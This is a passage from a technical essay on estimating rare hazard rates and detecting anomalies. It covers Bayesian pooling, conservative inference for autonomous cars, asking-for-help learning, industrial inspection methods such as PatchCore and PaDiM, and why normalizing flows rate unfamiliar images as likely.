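*Partial pooling* is the general form of this calculation. Let m be the average hazard rate across comparable regions, and let s say how many observations that average is worth. The estimate for a region with k hazards in n inputs is

(k + s·m) / (n + s)

With few local observations, the estimate stays near the average. As local records accumulate, it moves towards the region's own rate. An analyst can estimate s from how much the regions differ, since widely differing rates make the average a poor guide to any one of them. With an average of 1 per cent and no hazards in 1,000 local inputs, the results are:

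| Typical difference between a region's rate and the average | s | Estimate for the quiet region |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 10,000 | 0.91% |
| 1 percentage point | 100 | 0.09% |
| 7 percentage points | 1 | 0.001% |

The last two rows are the two Beta priors again.

Pooling assumes that, before looking at the records, the analyst has no reason to expect any one region to be safer or more dangerous than the rest. That assumption fails for a fenced motorway and a shopping street if the hazard is a pedestrian, because the analyst already expects fewer pedestrians on the motorway. NASA officials argued that the Shuttle also differed from other rockets because it carried people, and wrote that therefore "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". A real difference in design or inspection would be a good reason to give other rockets' records less weight,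 but carrying a crew does not by itself make a joint stronger. Feynman also noticed that the officials rejected the historical record of rockets while appealing to the Shuttle programme's own history of success.

Pooling data can also hide a danger. Combining all 24 Shuttle flights gives an estimated 29 per cent chance of O-ring damage at any temperature, although every cold flight had O-ring damage. Adding records from more hospitals repeats the error if the same intervention hides a hazard in all of them, as intensive care did for patients with asthma.

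### The least favourable prior

A safety regulator may not trust any single prior. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and other reliability researchers have developed an alternative called *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can justify, such as 90 per cent confidence that a system meets its design target. Many priors fit such a statement, and the method finds the one that least supports the safety claim.

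Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work this out for self-driving cars. Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the failure rate is at most a target ε. The claim to be tested is a looser one, that the rate is at most p. After n trials without failure, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest at p, only just bad enough to break the claim. A system so close to acceptable is the hardest kind of bad system to expose by testing. The resulting confidence in the claim is

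θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose that before the first launch a NASA manager had been 90 per cent confident that the Shuttle's loss rate was at most 1 in 100,000. After 24 safe flights, the formula gives 92 per cent confidence that the rate was at most 1 in 100, and almost all of that confidence comes from the manager's original belief.

Zhao and colleagues then ask how many miles a self-driving car must drive without a fatality to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than human drivers' rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The target rate, ε, is a hundred times lower than the human rate.

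| Method | Miles without a fatality |
|---|---|
| Classical test, used by the RAND Corporation | 275 million |
| Conservative inference, 90% initial confidence in the target | 69 million |
| Conservative inference, 10% initial confidence in the target | 476 million |

The cautious method can need fewer miles because it also uses earlier evidence, such as checks on a simple backup system that stops the car. The 90 per cent figure therefore needs as much scrutiny as the driving record. With these beliefs, no amount of safe driving can support a claim stricter than ε.

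The method also shows how little a clean record in one place may support a claim about another. Suppose a car has covered 69 million miles without a fatality in city A, and its maker wants to make the same claim for city B. If the assessor is certain that B is no more dangerous than A, the car needs no further testing. At 99 per cent certainty, it needs about 19 million miles in B. At 80 per cent, it needs about 170 million, which is more than it needed in A, because the assessor has no direct belief about whether the car meets its target in B.

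Beyond some point, a longer clean record in A makes the claim about B harder to support. At first, success in A is evidence against the car being unsafe in both cities. But an extremely long clean run starts to suggest that A is exceptionally easy, so the assessor's small doubt about B looks more serious.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, add a direct belief about the new setting. Their example is a car tested in winter that will also drive in summer, when 9 per cent of situations are adverse, compared with 14 per cent in winter. They assume 90 per cent confidence that summer is no worse than winter. A thousand winter trials without failure then replace only about 120 summer trials, and each further winter trial adds less.

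All these calculations treat trials as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop that assumption and find cases in which failure-free testing eventually lowers confidence in the system. In some of these cases, a perfect record supports a system less than a record with a few failures would. One possible reason is that an assessor would also see a long run without failures if the tests kept repeating the same easy case.

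The risk estimate also depends on how detailed the log is. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can block a car's planned manoeuvre. If the log records that the monitor made a mistake but not whether it was a false alarm or a miss, even a deliberately cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic. Labelling each mistake is hard because a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

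One practical response is to make smaller claims. Test flights cannot show that a type of airliner will be safe over its whole lifetime, which may include hundreds of millions of flights. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that certification needs only enough confidence for the first six months with a small fleet. Safe operation in those months then supports confidence in the next six, with more aircraft. A maker of hazard detectors could expand into new regions in the same way, provided it treats near misses as warnings.

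### From the region to the input at hand

A low hazard rate describes the region as a whole, and a particular input may still be dangerous. A detector can keep the two apart by using Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds of danger = prior odds × (probability of this evidence if dangerous / probability of this evidence if safe)

We get the prior odds from the region and the second factor from the input. Suppose the prior odds of danger are one in a million, and the detector finds a feature that is 1,000 times more likely in a dangerous input than in a safe one. The odds are now one in a thousand, so the input is still very probably safe despite the strong evidence.

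Whether to raise an alarm depends on the costs as well. Let q be the probability of danger, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If an alarm always prevents the harm, raising one has an expected cost of (1 − q)F, and staying silent has an expected cost of qM. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

q / (1 − q) > F / M

so the detector should raise it when the odds of danger exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. At odds of one in a thousand, the answer depends on how bad a miss would be:

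| A miss costs | Raise an alarm if the odds exceed | Decision at odds of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as much as a false alarm | 1 in 100 | stay silent |
| 10,000 times as much as a false alarm | 1 in 10,000 | raise an alarm |

In the second row, the detector is right to raise the alarm, even though only about one in a thousand such alarms would be real.

The choice of prior can also reverse the decision. Suppose that after 1,000 safe inputs, new evidence multiplies the odds of a hazard by 100, and that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The detector should then raise an alarm if the odds exceed 1 to 100. With a Beta(1, 99) prior, the odds are about 1 to 11, so it should raise an alarm. With a Beta(0.01, 0.99) prior, they are about 1 to 1,000, so it should not. With a prior of exactly zero, no evidence could trigger an alarm.

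For Challenger, an alarm meant postponing the launch. On the 11 per cent estimate, postponing was the better choice if losing the vehicle and crew was more than about eight times as bad as a delay, and on the 1 per cent estimate, if the loss was more than about a hundred times as bad. Both ratios ignore the smaller risk that would have remained on a warmer day, but it is hard to believe that a delay would have been even close to a hundredth as bad as the loss.

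The rule uses the average probability of danger, so a prior chosen to be cautious about another quantity can fail to be cautious about this one. Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable prior for confidence in a bound differs from the one for the expected failure rate. Using one in place of the other gives results that are too optimistic.

### Asking for help

A detector may have a third option of asking a person. If the person always answers correctly, asking is worthwhile when the loss from asking is less than both qM and (1 − q)F. When the odds of a hazard are one in a thousand and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss from staying silent is about a tenth of the loss from a false alarm, so the loss from asking must be smaller than that.

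This calculation requires a probability of danger, which may not be available for an unfamiliar input. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that decides when to ask for help without knowing this probability. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these chances is the agent's overall chance of avoiding it. The agent never learns these chances. The researchers want the gap between the agent's overall chance and the mentor's to shrink to zero as T grows, along with the share of rounds in which the agent asks.

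Their central assumption is *local generalisation*, which means that knowledge transfers between similar inputs. If the agent faces input x and copies what the mentor would do for another input x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most

L × (distance between x and x′)

for some fixed number L. This is a form of nearness bias, but as a claim about the world: similar situations really do call for similar actions.

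The assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues divide the possible inputs into more small sections than the agent can ask the mentor about, and let the safe action vary freely between them, so the agent has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over many rounds catastrophe becomes almost certain, even though the mentor would have avoided it.

The researchers therefore also require that the mentor's behaviour be simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are tolerable. Their algorithm keeps a weighted collection of candidate rules and questions the mentor at random intervals to see which rules do well. In the other rounds, it picks a rule and finds the most similar past input for which the mentor took the action that the rule proposes. If that input is too far away, the agent asks the mentor instead of acting. With n features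 describing each input, the gap shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), so both goals hold in the long run.

The agent's questions can take a very long time to become rare. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent asks about 100,000 questions in a million rounds with one feature, and about 720,000 with ten. The guarantee also only compares the agent with its mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor may learn to be careless.

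*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions have permanent consequences and which must also do useful work. It uses a "Heaven or Hell" problem to illustrate why such an agent needs a mentor. One untried action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent that can learn only by trying them cannot tell beforehand which is which.

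The hardest case for this approach is a hazard that closely resembles safe inputs. Suppose a dangerous input lies at a distance of 0.01 from one where the mentor said to proceed, and proceeding there would certainly cause a catastrophe. L must then be at least 100, and the bound on the gap grows in proportion to L. In the version of the algorithm with the guarantee, an agent with ten features and a million rounds asks only when the nearest relevant example is more than about 0.27 away, so it will proceed here without asking if its current rule says to proceed. The asking distance would fall below 0.01 only for an agent planning more than 10^21 rounds.

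If hazards can lie arbitrarily close to safe inputs, no finite L is large enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that when any departure from the mentor's action is fatal, however similar the inputs, no algorithm can give this guarantee in general, even if the mentor's behaviour is simple in the sense they require. A designer can reduce the problem by measuring distance with features that separate dangerous inputs from safe ones, so that a street with a person in it counts as far from the same street empty. But choosing those features requires some idea of what the hazard will look like.

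## Factory inspection systems trained only on good parts

Engineers setting up an inspection system seldom know what defects a new production line will produce, and they may have no defective parts to photograph. Good parts are plentiful, so engineers train most systems only on those. They still need features that place defective parts far from good ones, which they usually take from a network trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs, hoping that features useful for telling fur from grass will also separate a scratch from smooth metal.

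The designers also have to decide whether the detector should compare each spot on a new part with the same spot on good parts or with every spot on those parts.

### How PatchCore scores a part

PatchCore, which Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, makes the second choice. It works in four steps:

1. A pretrained convolutional network, which PatchCore leaves unchanged, turns a picture into a grid of vectors. Each vector describes one small patch and its immediate surroundings.
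2. PatchCore puts the vectors from all the good parts into one memory, whatever their position.
3. It thins the memory by repeatedly keeping the vector farthest from those already kept, so that every discarded vector has a similar one left in the memory.
4. For a new part, it measures the distance from each patch's vector to the nearest stored one. The largest of these distances is the score for the whole part.

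A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 784 vectors, and the 200 to 300 training pictures of a typical product give about 200,000, according to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026). When Roth and colleagues kept only 1 per cent of the vectors in memory, the time per picture fell from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds and accuracy hardly changed. They took the vectors from the network's middle layers because the last layers specialise in ImageNet's categories, which have little to do with factory parts.

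Suppose each picture has only three patches and each vector only two numbers. The product is a connector with a red wire on the left, bare plastic in the middle and a blue wire on the right.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good connector A | (10, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 10) |
| Good connector B | (10, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 10) |

To reduce these six vectors to three, we first keep (0, 0). The vectors farthest from it are (10, 1) and (1, 10), both 10.05 away, and we keep (10, 1). Of the rest, (1, 10) is farthest from the stored vectors, so we keep it too. Each of the three discarded vectors is 1 away from a stored one.

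A new good connector has the vectors (10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 10). Each is 1 away from its nearest stored vector, so the connector scores 1. On another connector, a scratch changes the middle vector to (4, 3). The nearest stored vector is (0, 0), at a distance of √(4² + 3²) = 5, so this connector scores 5. Any threshold between 1 and 5 separates the two connectors.

Taking the largest distance matters because averaging would hide a small scratch. If one of the 784 patches in a real picture scored 5 and the others scored 1, the average would be 1.005, almost the same as if every patch were normal.

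PatchCore applies nearness bias to patches instead of whole pictures. This prevents familiar surroundings from offsetting a strange patch, as they did under the nearest-neighbour rule in the first section. PatchCore also has local-feature bias because it compares every patch with the same memory, so the scratch would score 5 in any of the three places.

### One memory or a separate standard for each place

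Defard, Setkov and colleagues (2020) had made the other choice in *PaDiM*. For each position in the grid, their system calculates the average μ of the good parts' vectors and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how those vectors vary. A new patch x at that position scores

M(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This *Mahalanobis distance* measures a departure relative to the usual variation at that position. For a single feature that normally varies by 0.5 at one position and by 5 at another, a departure of 5 scores 10 at the first and 1 at the second. The highest patch score is again the score for the whole picture.

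Two connectors are too few to estimate a covariance matrix, but the plain distance from each position's average shows how the two approaches differ.

| New connector | Score with one pooled memory | Score with separate averages |
|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 1.1 |
| scratch in the middle | 5 | 4.6 |
| red wire missing | 1 | 10.0 |
| wires swapped | 1 | 13.8 |
| good, but back to front on the belt | 1 | 13.8 |

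Both approaches find the scratch. The pooled memory misses the swapped wires and the missing wire because blue wire and bare plastic are both normal somewhere on the part. The detector that applied one temperature rule to both the Antarctic and the Amazon had the same problem. Separate averages catch both wiring faults but also reject the good connector that arrived back to front.

In this example, the swapped connector and the reversed one produce the same vectors, so no score based on those vectors could accept one and reject the other. If a clamp holds every part in the same position, the engineers can use separate statistics for each image position. If parts arrive at any angle, the engineers need to pool the statistics across positions or align the images first.

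Pooling also provides far more examples for comparison. With about 240 pictures of each product, PaDiM has about 240 vectors for each position, while PatchCore can compare a patch with vectors from the whole part. With the same type of network, PatchCore reached an AUROC of 99.1 per cent on MVTec AD, the standard set of test pictures, and PaDiM reached 95.3 per cent. The objects in those pictures are centred and aligned, which should have favoured PaDiM. But the two systems differ in other ways, so pooling may not account for the whole gap.

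Defard and colleagues tested the need for alignment by randomly rotating pictures by up to 10 degrees and randomly cropping them, in both training and testing. Their measure, PRO, scores how well a system outlines defects and gives small defects as much weight as large ones. PaDiM's score fell from 92.1 to 73.1. The score of SPADE, an earlier nearest-neighbour method, fell further, from 91.7 to 69.0, so position-by-position statistics can't be the only reason for the drop.

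A real PatchCore memory holds more information about position than the one in the example. Each vector reflects some of the patch's surroundings, and convolutional networks can infer position from the borders of an image. A misplaced component may therefore change the vectors around it enough to raise the score.

### Near-perfect scores on MVTec AD

The German company MVTec released the inspection data set MVTec AD in 2019. It contains 5,354 pictures in 15 categories: ten of objects, such as screws and capsules, and five of textures, such as leather and carpet. *MIAD* (2022), which introduces another inspection data set, reports that MVTec AD has 3,629 good pictures for training, and 467 good and 1,258 defective ones for testing.

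Roth and colleagues raised PatchCore's AUROC to 99.6 per cent by combining several networks and using larger pictures. Even the standard version misclassified only 42 of the 1,725 test pictures. But they got that count by choosing the threshold that worked best on the test pictures, which a factory without defective examples could not do. Almost three quarters of the test pictures show defects, a far higher share than on any working production line.

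Another common practice made these results look better than they would on a real line. The developers of PatchCore and PaDiM shrank each picture to 256 by 256 pixels and kept only the central 224 by 224, which discards 23 per cent of its area. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by employees of the car-parts maker Valeo, criticises this cropping. It can raise the score by removing false alarms near the edges, but it relies on the assumption that no defect will ever appear there. Like the lack of a goal for jaywalkers in Uber's system, this assumption lies outside the trained model.

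### Missing, miscounted and misplaced parts

Researchers distinguish *structural anomalies*, such as scratches, dents and cracks, from *logical anomalies*, which break a rule about how a product should be assembled. A component may be missing, duplicated or misplaced even though everything visible looks perfect. Baitieva and colleagues explain that a detector can usually find a structural defect by looking for something abnormal, but finding a logical one may require detecting that something normal is absent. In the connector example, the missing red wire left only bare plastic, which was already in the memory.

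Keeping separate statistics for each position works only when the layout is fixed. Suppose a bag should contain two screws, which can lie anywhere in it. Over many good bags, every position sometimes shows a screw and sometimes plastic. A bag with one screw or three therefore looks normal at every position, and the detector would have to count the screws to reject it.

MVTec LOCO AD, released in 2022, tests detection of both kinds of defect. *Unveiling the Unseen* (2023), a survey of explainable anomaly detection, describes it as having 3,644 pictures in five categories modelled on real inspection tasks. The test set has 575 pictures of good items and 993 of defective ones.

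Baitieva and colleagues ran eight methods on MVTec LOCO AD, and the best reached an AUROC of only 84.3 per cent. They also reported a measure used in industry, the share of good parts that a system passes when its threshold lets through 2 per cent of the bad ones. This share ranged from 13.4 to 30.4 per cent, so people would have to recheck at least two thirds of the good parts. These figures combine structural and logical defects, so they do not show how much of the difficulty comes from the logical ones.

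The researchers left out EfficientAD, which has a separate branch that analyses the whole image, because a patent limits its commercial use. They write that without it, the field lacks a freely available model that detects logical defects well enough for production.

### MVTec AD 2 and changes in lighting

MVTec made its next benchmark, MVTec AD 2, harder. It has 8,004 high-resolution pictures of eight products, including transparent vials, shiny cans and piles of walnuts. *RoBiS* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that over a fifth of the defects cover fewer than 281 pixels, and the smallest covers five, in pictures of up to five million pixels.

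The training pictures show good parts under regular lighting. One private test set uses the same lighting, and the other shows the same scenes under a mix of regular and new lighting. MVTec keeps the correct answers for both sets secret and scores entries on its own server. In the 2025 challenge based on this data, each account could submit only two entries a week, which made it hard to tune a system to the test pictures.

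Entries receive a pixel F1 score, which combines *precision*, the share of flagged pixels that are really defective, and *recall*, the share of defective pixels that the system flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a system outlines an area twice the size of a defect and covers the defect completely, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.67. So an F1 score of 50 per cent does not mean that the system misses half the defects. Unlike AUROC, F1 also requires a threshold.

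The original baselines did badly. The organisers of the 2025 challenge report its official results in *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 result in the table comes from *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026).

| System | Year of challenge | F1, regular lighting | F1, mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | baseline | 3.7% | 3.4% |
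| RD | baseline | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| MSFlow | baseline | 21.8% | 9.0% |
| SuperAD | 2025 | 47.8% | 43.2% |
| RoBiS | 2025 | 51.0% | 46.5% |
| ISVL | 2025 (winner) | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperADD | 2026 | 57.4% | 54.4% |

A pooled memory of patches can work on realistic pictures despite PatchCore's score, but the features and the processing around it had to improve. SuperAD uses such a memory with vectors from DINOv2, a newer pretrained network. SuperADD keeps the same basic method and replaces DINOv2 with its successor, DINOv3.

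RoBiS instead tries to reconstruct the normal content of a picture and flags what it cannot reconstruct. Li and colleagues cut each picture into overlapping squares so that small defects would not vanish when they shrank it, and they varied the brightness of the training pictures. They also used SAM, a general tool for outlining objects, to redraw the outlines of suspected defects and fill them in. On the public test pictures, SAM raised F1 from 34.4 to 46.9 per cent, mostly by filling in defects in fabric. A factory that only needs to accept or reject each part would gain much less from that step. On the private pictures with regular lighting, RoBiS scored 79.6 per cent for judging whole pictures rather than individual pixels.

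The rules of the VAND 4.0 Challenge, held in April and May 2026, also changed what the scores mean. Roming and colleagues note that successful entries in 2025 often used different designs or settings for different products, whereas the 2026 rules required the same design and settings for all eight products. SuperAD had set its threshold for each product using test pictures with known defects. A factory could set SuperADD's threshold without having seen a defect. The method sets aside an eighth of the good training pictures, finds the distance that 95 per cent of their patches stay below, and multiplies that distance by a fixed factor of about 1.3 to 1.5.

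Systems have also become less sensitive to lighting. Changing to mixed lighting lowered MSFlow's average score by 59 per cent, but lowered ISVL's by 4 per cent and SuperADD's by 5 per cent. Some individual results were much worse than these averages. For example, SuperADD's score on cans fell from 11.6 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

Changes in lighting can affect the detection of defective pictures and the outlining of defects to different degrees. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) compares two versions of the reconstruction model behind RoBiS. Under one kind of altered lighting, the first version's AUROC fell 5.1 points for detecting defective pictures and 4.3 points for outlining defects. The second version's fell only 1.7 points for detection but 9.3 for outlining. The researchers trained each version only once, so the exact gaps may be partly due to chance.

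SuperADD also had trouble with position. Its network, a vision transformer that draws on the whole picture, raised false alarms in empty areas it had not seen during training. Roming and colleagues reduced these by giving it one square of the picture at a time, which improved results for most products but not for fabric or vials. SuperADD still often fails to detect missing parts, such as the broken-off piece of a wall plug or the contents of an empty vial. The narrower view probably doesn't help there, because a square showing only empty background gives no indication that something should be in it.

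### Training on artificial defects

Engineers can also create the missing examples of defects by editing pictures of good parts. They might paste a strange texture onto the surface, or cut out a piece of the picture and put it somewhere else. If they place these artificial defects at random, every region contains some, including regions where real defects have never occurred.

*Noise & Pattern* (Bauer and Müller, 2025) argues for this approach using an autoencoder, a network that takes in a picture and produces a copy of it. An autoencoder trained only to copy pictures of good parts often copies defects accurately too, so comparing the copy with the original doesn't reveal them. Bauer and Müller instead add artificial defects of varied texture, shape and transparency to the training pictures and teach the autoencoder to remove them. At test time, the system locates defects by finding where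 the repaired picture differs from the original.

Their training minimises

‖f(x̂ + ε) − (x + ε)‖²

where x is a good picture, x̂ is the damaged copy, ε is faint random noise and f is the network. The noise appears in both the input and the target, so the network has to remove the damage but leave the noise. Bauer and Müller show that, for faint noise, this is roughly equivalent to adding a penalty of

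σ²‖J − I‖²

where σ is the strength of the noise and J describes how each output pixel responds to each input pixel. The penalty is zero when J equals I, the identity matrix, which means that small changes in the input pass straight through to the output. This helps the network preserve the harmless variation between good parts.

Their system reached an AUROC of 99.9 per cent on MVTec AD, and they conclude that training doesn't strictly need real defects if the artificial ones capture the essential aspects of structural damage. They exclude logical anomalies. Results on defects from real production lines are less encouraging. Baitieva and colleagues compared PatchCore, which uses no artificial defects, with three methods that use them. DRAEM pastes textures onto pictures, SimpleNet adds noise to the network's features, and GLASS alters both pictures and features.

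| Data set | PatchCore | DRAEM | SimpleNet | GLASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SensumSODF (pills) | 93.2 | 86.1 | 85.8 | 95.5 |
| BTAD (three industrial products) | 95.5 | 89.6 | 89.7 | 90.9 |
| VIADUCT (12 categories) | 86.5 | 79.8 | 85.8 | 76.9 |
| VAD (one product) | 88.0 | 57.7 | 69.7 | 79.2 |

The figures are AUROC in per cent. Training on artificial defects can prepare a system for real ones, but not reliably. GLASS, which trains this way, did best on the pills. DRAEM also uses artificial defects, but it did little better than guessing on VAD, which has more than 20 kinds of defect, including logical ones.

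Artificial defects can supply training examples in regions where real hazards were missing, but they may not look like real defects. A model that learns to recognise pasted textures may have learned nothing about hairline cracks. To create a logical defect, the designer also has to know the rule it breaks. GLASS needs masks that separate the product from the background, so whoever prepares the masks limits where its artificial defects can appear.

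Training on real defects may not help much either. Two methods that used VAD's 1,000 defective training pictures reached 88.6 and 89.0 per cent, hardly more than PatchCore's 88.0 without them. Baitieva and colleagues suggest that this is partly because some methods that train on real defects also generate artificial ones, which may differ from the real ones. The result is therefore better evidence about these two methods than about the value of real examples.

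### From benchmark to production line

PatchCore had an AUROC of 88 per cent on VAD, but with its threshold set to miss 2 per cent of the bad parts, it passed only 16.5 per cent of the good ones. Inspectors would have to recheck 8,350 of every 10,000 good parts. Another method, MMR, had a slightly lower AUROC of 87.6 per cent but passed 27.6 per cent of the good parts at the same miss rate, so it would have saved more work.

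Baitieva and colleagues also criticise developers who use the test pictures to decide when to stop training. In their own experiment on VAD, SimpleNet scored 68.4 per cent after a training run of fixed length, and 82.5 per cent when they stopped it early using separate pictures that included defects. A factory with no defective parts could not choose the stopping point that way.

One simple remedy is to use larger images. Raising the image size from 256 to 512 pixels a side increased the share of good parts that PatchCore passed from 40.9 to 60.0 per cent, averaged over three data sets. Larger images made some other methods worse, so the best size has to be found separately for each method.

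Factory data is not always this difficult. In *Mahalanobis PatchCore*, Ferrari, Osmani and Lamma (2026) tested PatchCore on private images from three inspection tasks for pharmaceutical containers, such as glass ampoules, and obtained an average AUROC of 98.1 per cent. They raised this to 98.6 per cent by rescaling the vectors to account for how features vary together, as PaDiM does, but with one covariance matrix for the whole memory. The single matrix keeps the tolerance to shifts in position that pooling provides.

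Conditions on a production line also change after training. Baitieva and colleagues added noise, blur, shadows and changes of perspective to their test pictures. PatchCore's average AUROC fell from 91.6 to 74.4 per cent, and RD's fell from 90.7 to 48.6, about the level of guessing. A detector that flags any departure from its training pictures will react to a new shadow as well as to a new defect. The researchers point out that engineers could therefore use such detectors to tell when conditions have changed.

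Some of the training pictures may show defective parts, because human inspectors can miss up to a quarter of some kinds of defect. When researchers replaced 4 per cent of the good training pictures with defective ones, PatchCore's AUROC fell only from 89.2 to 87.3 per cent, but its score for outlining defects fell from 91.4 to 81.9. RD's outlining score fell only from 92.9 to 91.5.

PatchCore's thinning step may explain the difference, though the researchers did not test this. Thinning keeps the vectors farthest from the rest, and a defect's vector is likely to be one of them. If the example's training data had included the scratched connector, and the memory had room for a fourth vector, thinning would have kept the scratch's vector, (4, 3). An identical scratch would then score 0 anywhere on a connector. With separate statistics for each position, the scratch in the training data would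 have affected scores only at the middle patch.

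## Image models that rate unfamiliar pictures as more normal than their training data

A detector can estimate how probable a whole picture is and flag improbable ones, instead of measuring distances between patches as PatchCore does. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994, and by 2018 it looked practical because generative models (networks that learn to produce new pictures like their training pictures) had become good at modelling photographs. Researchers then found that these models assigned higher probabilities to some completely unfamiliar pictures than to their own training data. A preference for local structure seems to be a large part of the problem, although it helped networks recognise letters in new places.

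### How a flow computes a likelihood

A *normalizing flow* is a generative model that turns a picture x into an equally long list of numbers z = f(x), using only steps that it can reverse. Training adjusts f so that the z values of the training pictures look like random draws from a standard bell curve. The flow can then compute the exact likelihood of any picture with the change-of-variables formula:

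log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term measures how ordinary z is under the bell curve, and the second measures how much f stretches the space around x. If x is a single number and f doubles it, x = 0.5 becomes z = 1, where the bell curve has a density of 0.242. Each small interval of x maps to an interval of z twice as wide, so the density at x = 0.5 is 2 × 0.242 = 0.484.

RealNVP and Glow, two widely used flows, build f from *coupling layers*. Each layer leaves some pixels unchanged and uses them to transform the others:

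new value = (old value + t) × e^s

A small network computes t and s from the unchanged pixels. The layer's stretching term is the sum of its s values, so training favours a large s. But a large s also magnifies whatever remains after adding t to a pixel's old value, which moves z away from the peak of the bell curve. The likelihood is highest when t almost cancels the old value, so the network has to predict each changed pixel from the unchanged ones.

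### House numbers and CIFAR-10

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of objects such as dogs, horses and trucks, then measured the likelihood Glow assigned to photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They reported it in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the 3,072 colour values in a picture, so a lower number means a more probable picture.

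| Pictures | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| a single flat colour | 0.589 |

The two test sets differ by 1.075 bits per value, or about 3,300 bits per picture, so the model gave a typical house-number picture about 2^3,300 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 test picture.

A model trained on pictures of clothing also rated handwritten digits as more probable than clothing, and two other kinds of generative model made the same kind of error. Averaging five models did not help, and neither would stopping the training early. But a model trained on house numbers correctly rated CIFAR-10 pictures as less probable than house numbers.

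Nalisnick and colleagues traced part of the effect to how much the pixel values vary. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them, so they lie nearer the middle of the range the model covers. For a simplified version of Glow, an approximate calculation predicted that the model would rate the house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10, whatever values its weights took. Moving pixels towards mid-grey also raised the likelihood of both sets of images, as expected if this explanation is right.

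### What neighbouring pixels have in common

An *out-of-distribution input* is a kind of input that the process generating the training data would rarely or never produce, such as a house number for a model of CIFAR-10. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, attributed the failure to what coupling layers learn to predict. RealNVP hides pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours, and neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any photograph. A RealNVP model trained on images of clothing also accurately predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits.

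A simple flow shows why smooth pictures score so well. Suppose it subtracts each pixel's neighbour from the pixel and multiplies the difference by a fixed scale to get z. If neighbours in the training pictures typically differ by 0.1, the scale that maximises the training likelihood is 10, which makes z typically 1. In a smoother, unfamiliar picture, where neighbours differ by 0.02, z is 0.2. The scale is the same for both pictures, so their log-likelihoods differ only through the bell curve's term, −z²/2, which is −0.5 for the training picture and −0.02 for the unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar picture therefore scores about 0.7 bits higher per value, or 2,100 bits higher over 3,072 values. More training would not remove this advantage, because the scale already fits the training data as well as possible.

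Kirichenko and colleagues then hid the whole top or bottom half of the picture at each layer so that the flow could not rely on neighbouring pixels. The later layers still predicted the hidden half of a digit almost perfectly. A network trained on clothing could not have predicted that half unaided, so the researchers concluded that an earlier layer had encoded information about it in the visible half.

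They also proved that the training objective cannot rule out such solutions. For any model and any finite set of pictures outside the training data, there is another model that gives every training picture the same density as the first but gives those other pictures an arbitrarily high density. Both models fit the training data equally well, just as the general rule and the regional one both fit the three filled cells. Which model training produces therefore depends on inductive bias, and flows are biased towards rating all smooth, structured pictures as probable.

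A normalizing flow can learn to separate two image collections if training also lowers the likelihood it assigns to the unfamiliar one. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow this way, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar collection and house numbers as the unfamiliar one. The flow learned to reject house numbers but still gave photographs of faces about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. Training against one known hazard may therefore do little to help a model detect a different one.

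### Changing the flow or its input

The researchers made two changes to keep the flow from copying local detail. They used a new hiding pattern, in which information about a quarter of the picture had to pass through several layers before it could help predict that quarter, and they added a narrow bottleneck inside the networks that compute s and t. Both changes made clothing more probable than digits on average. For a flow trained on faces, they narrowed the gap, but house numbers still scored slightly higher than faces.

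RealNVP worked better when the researchers fitted it to image features instead of pixels. They extracted 1,792 features from each picture with EfficientNet, a network trained on ImageNet.

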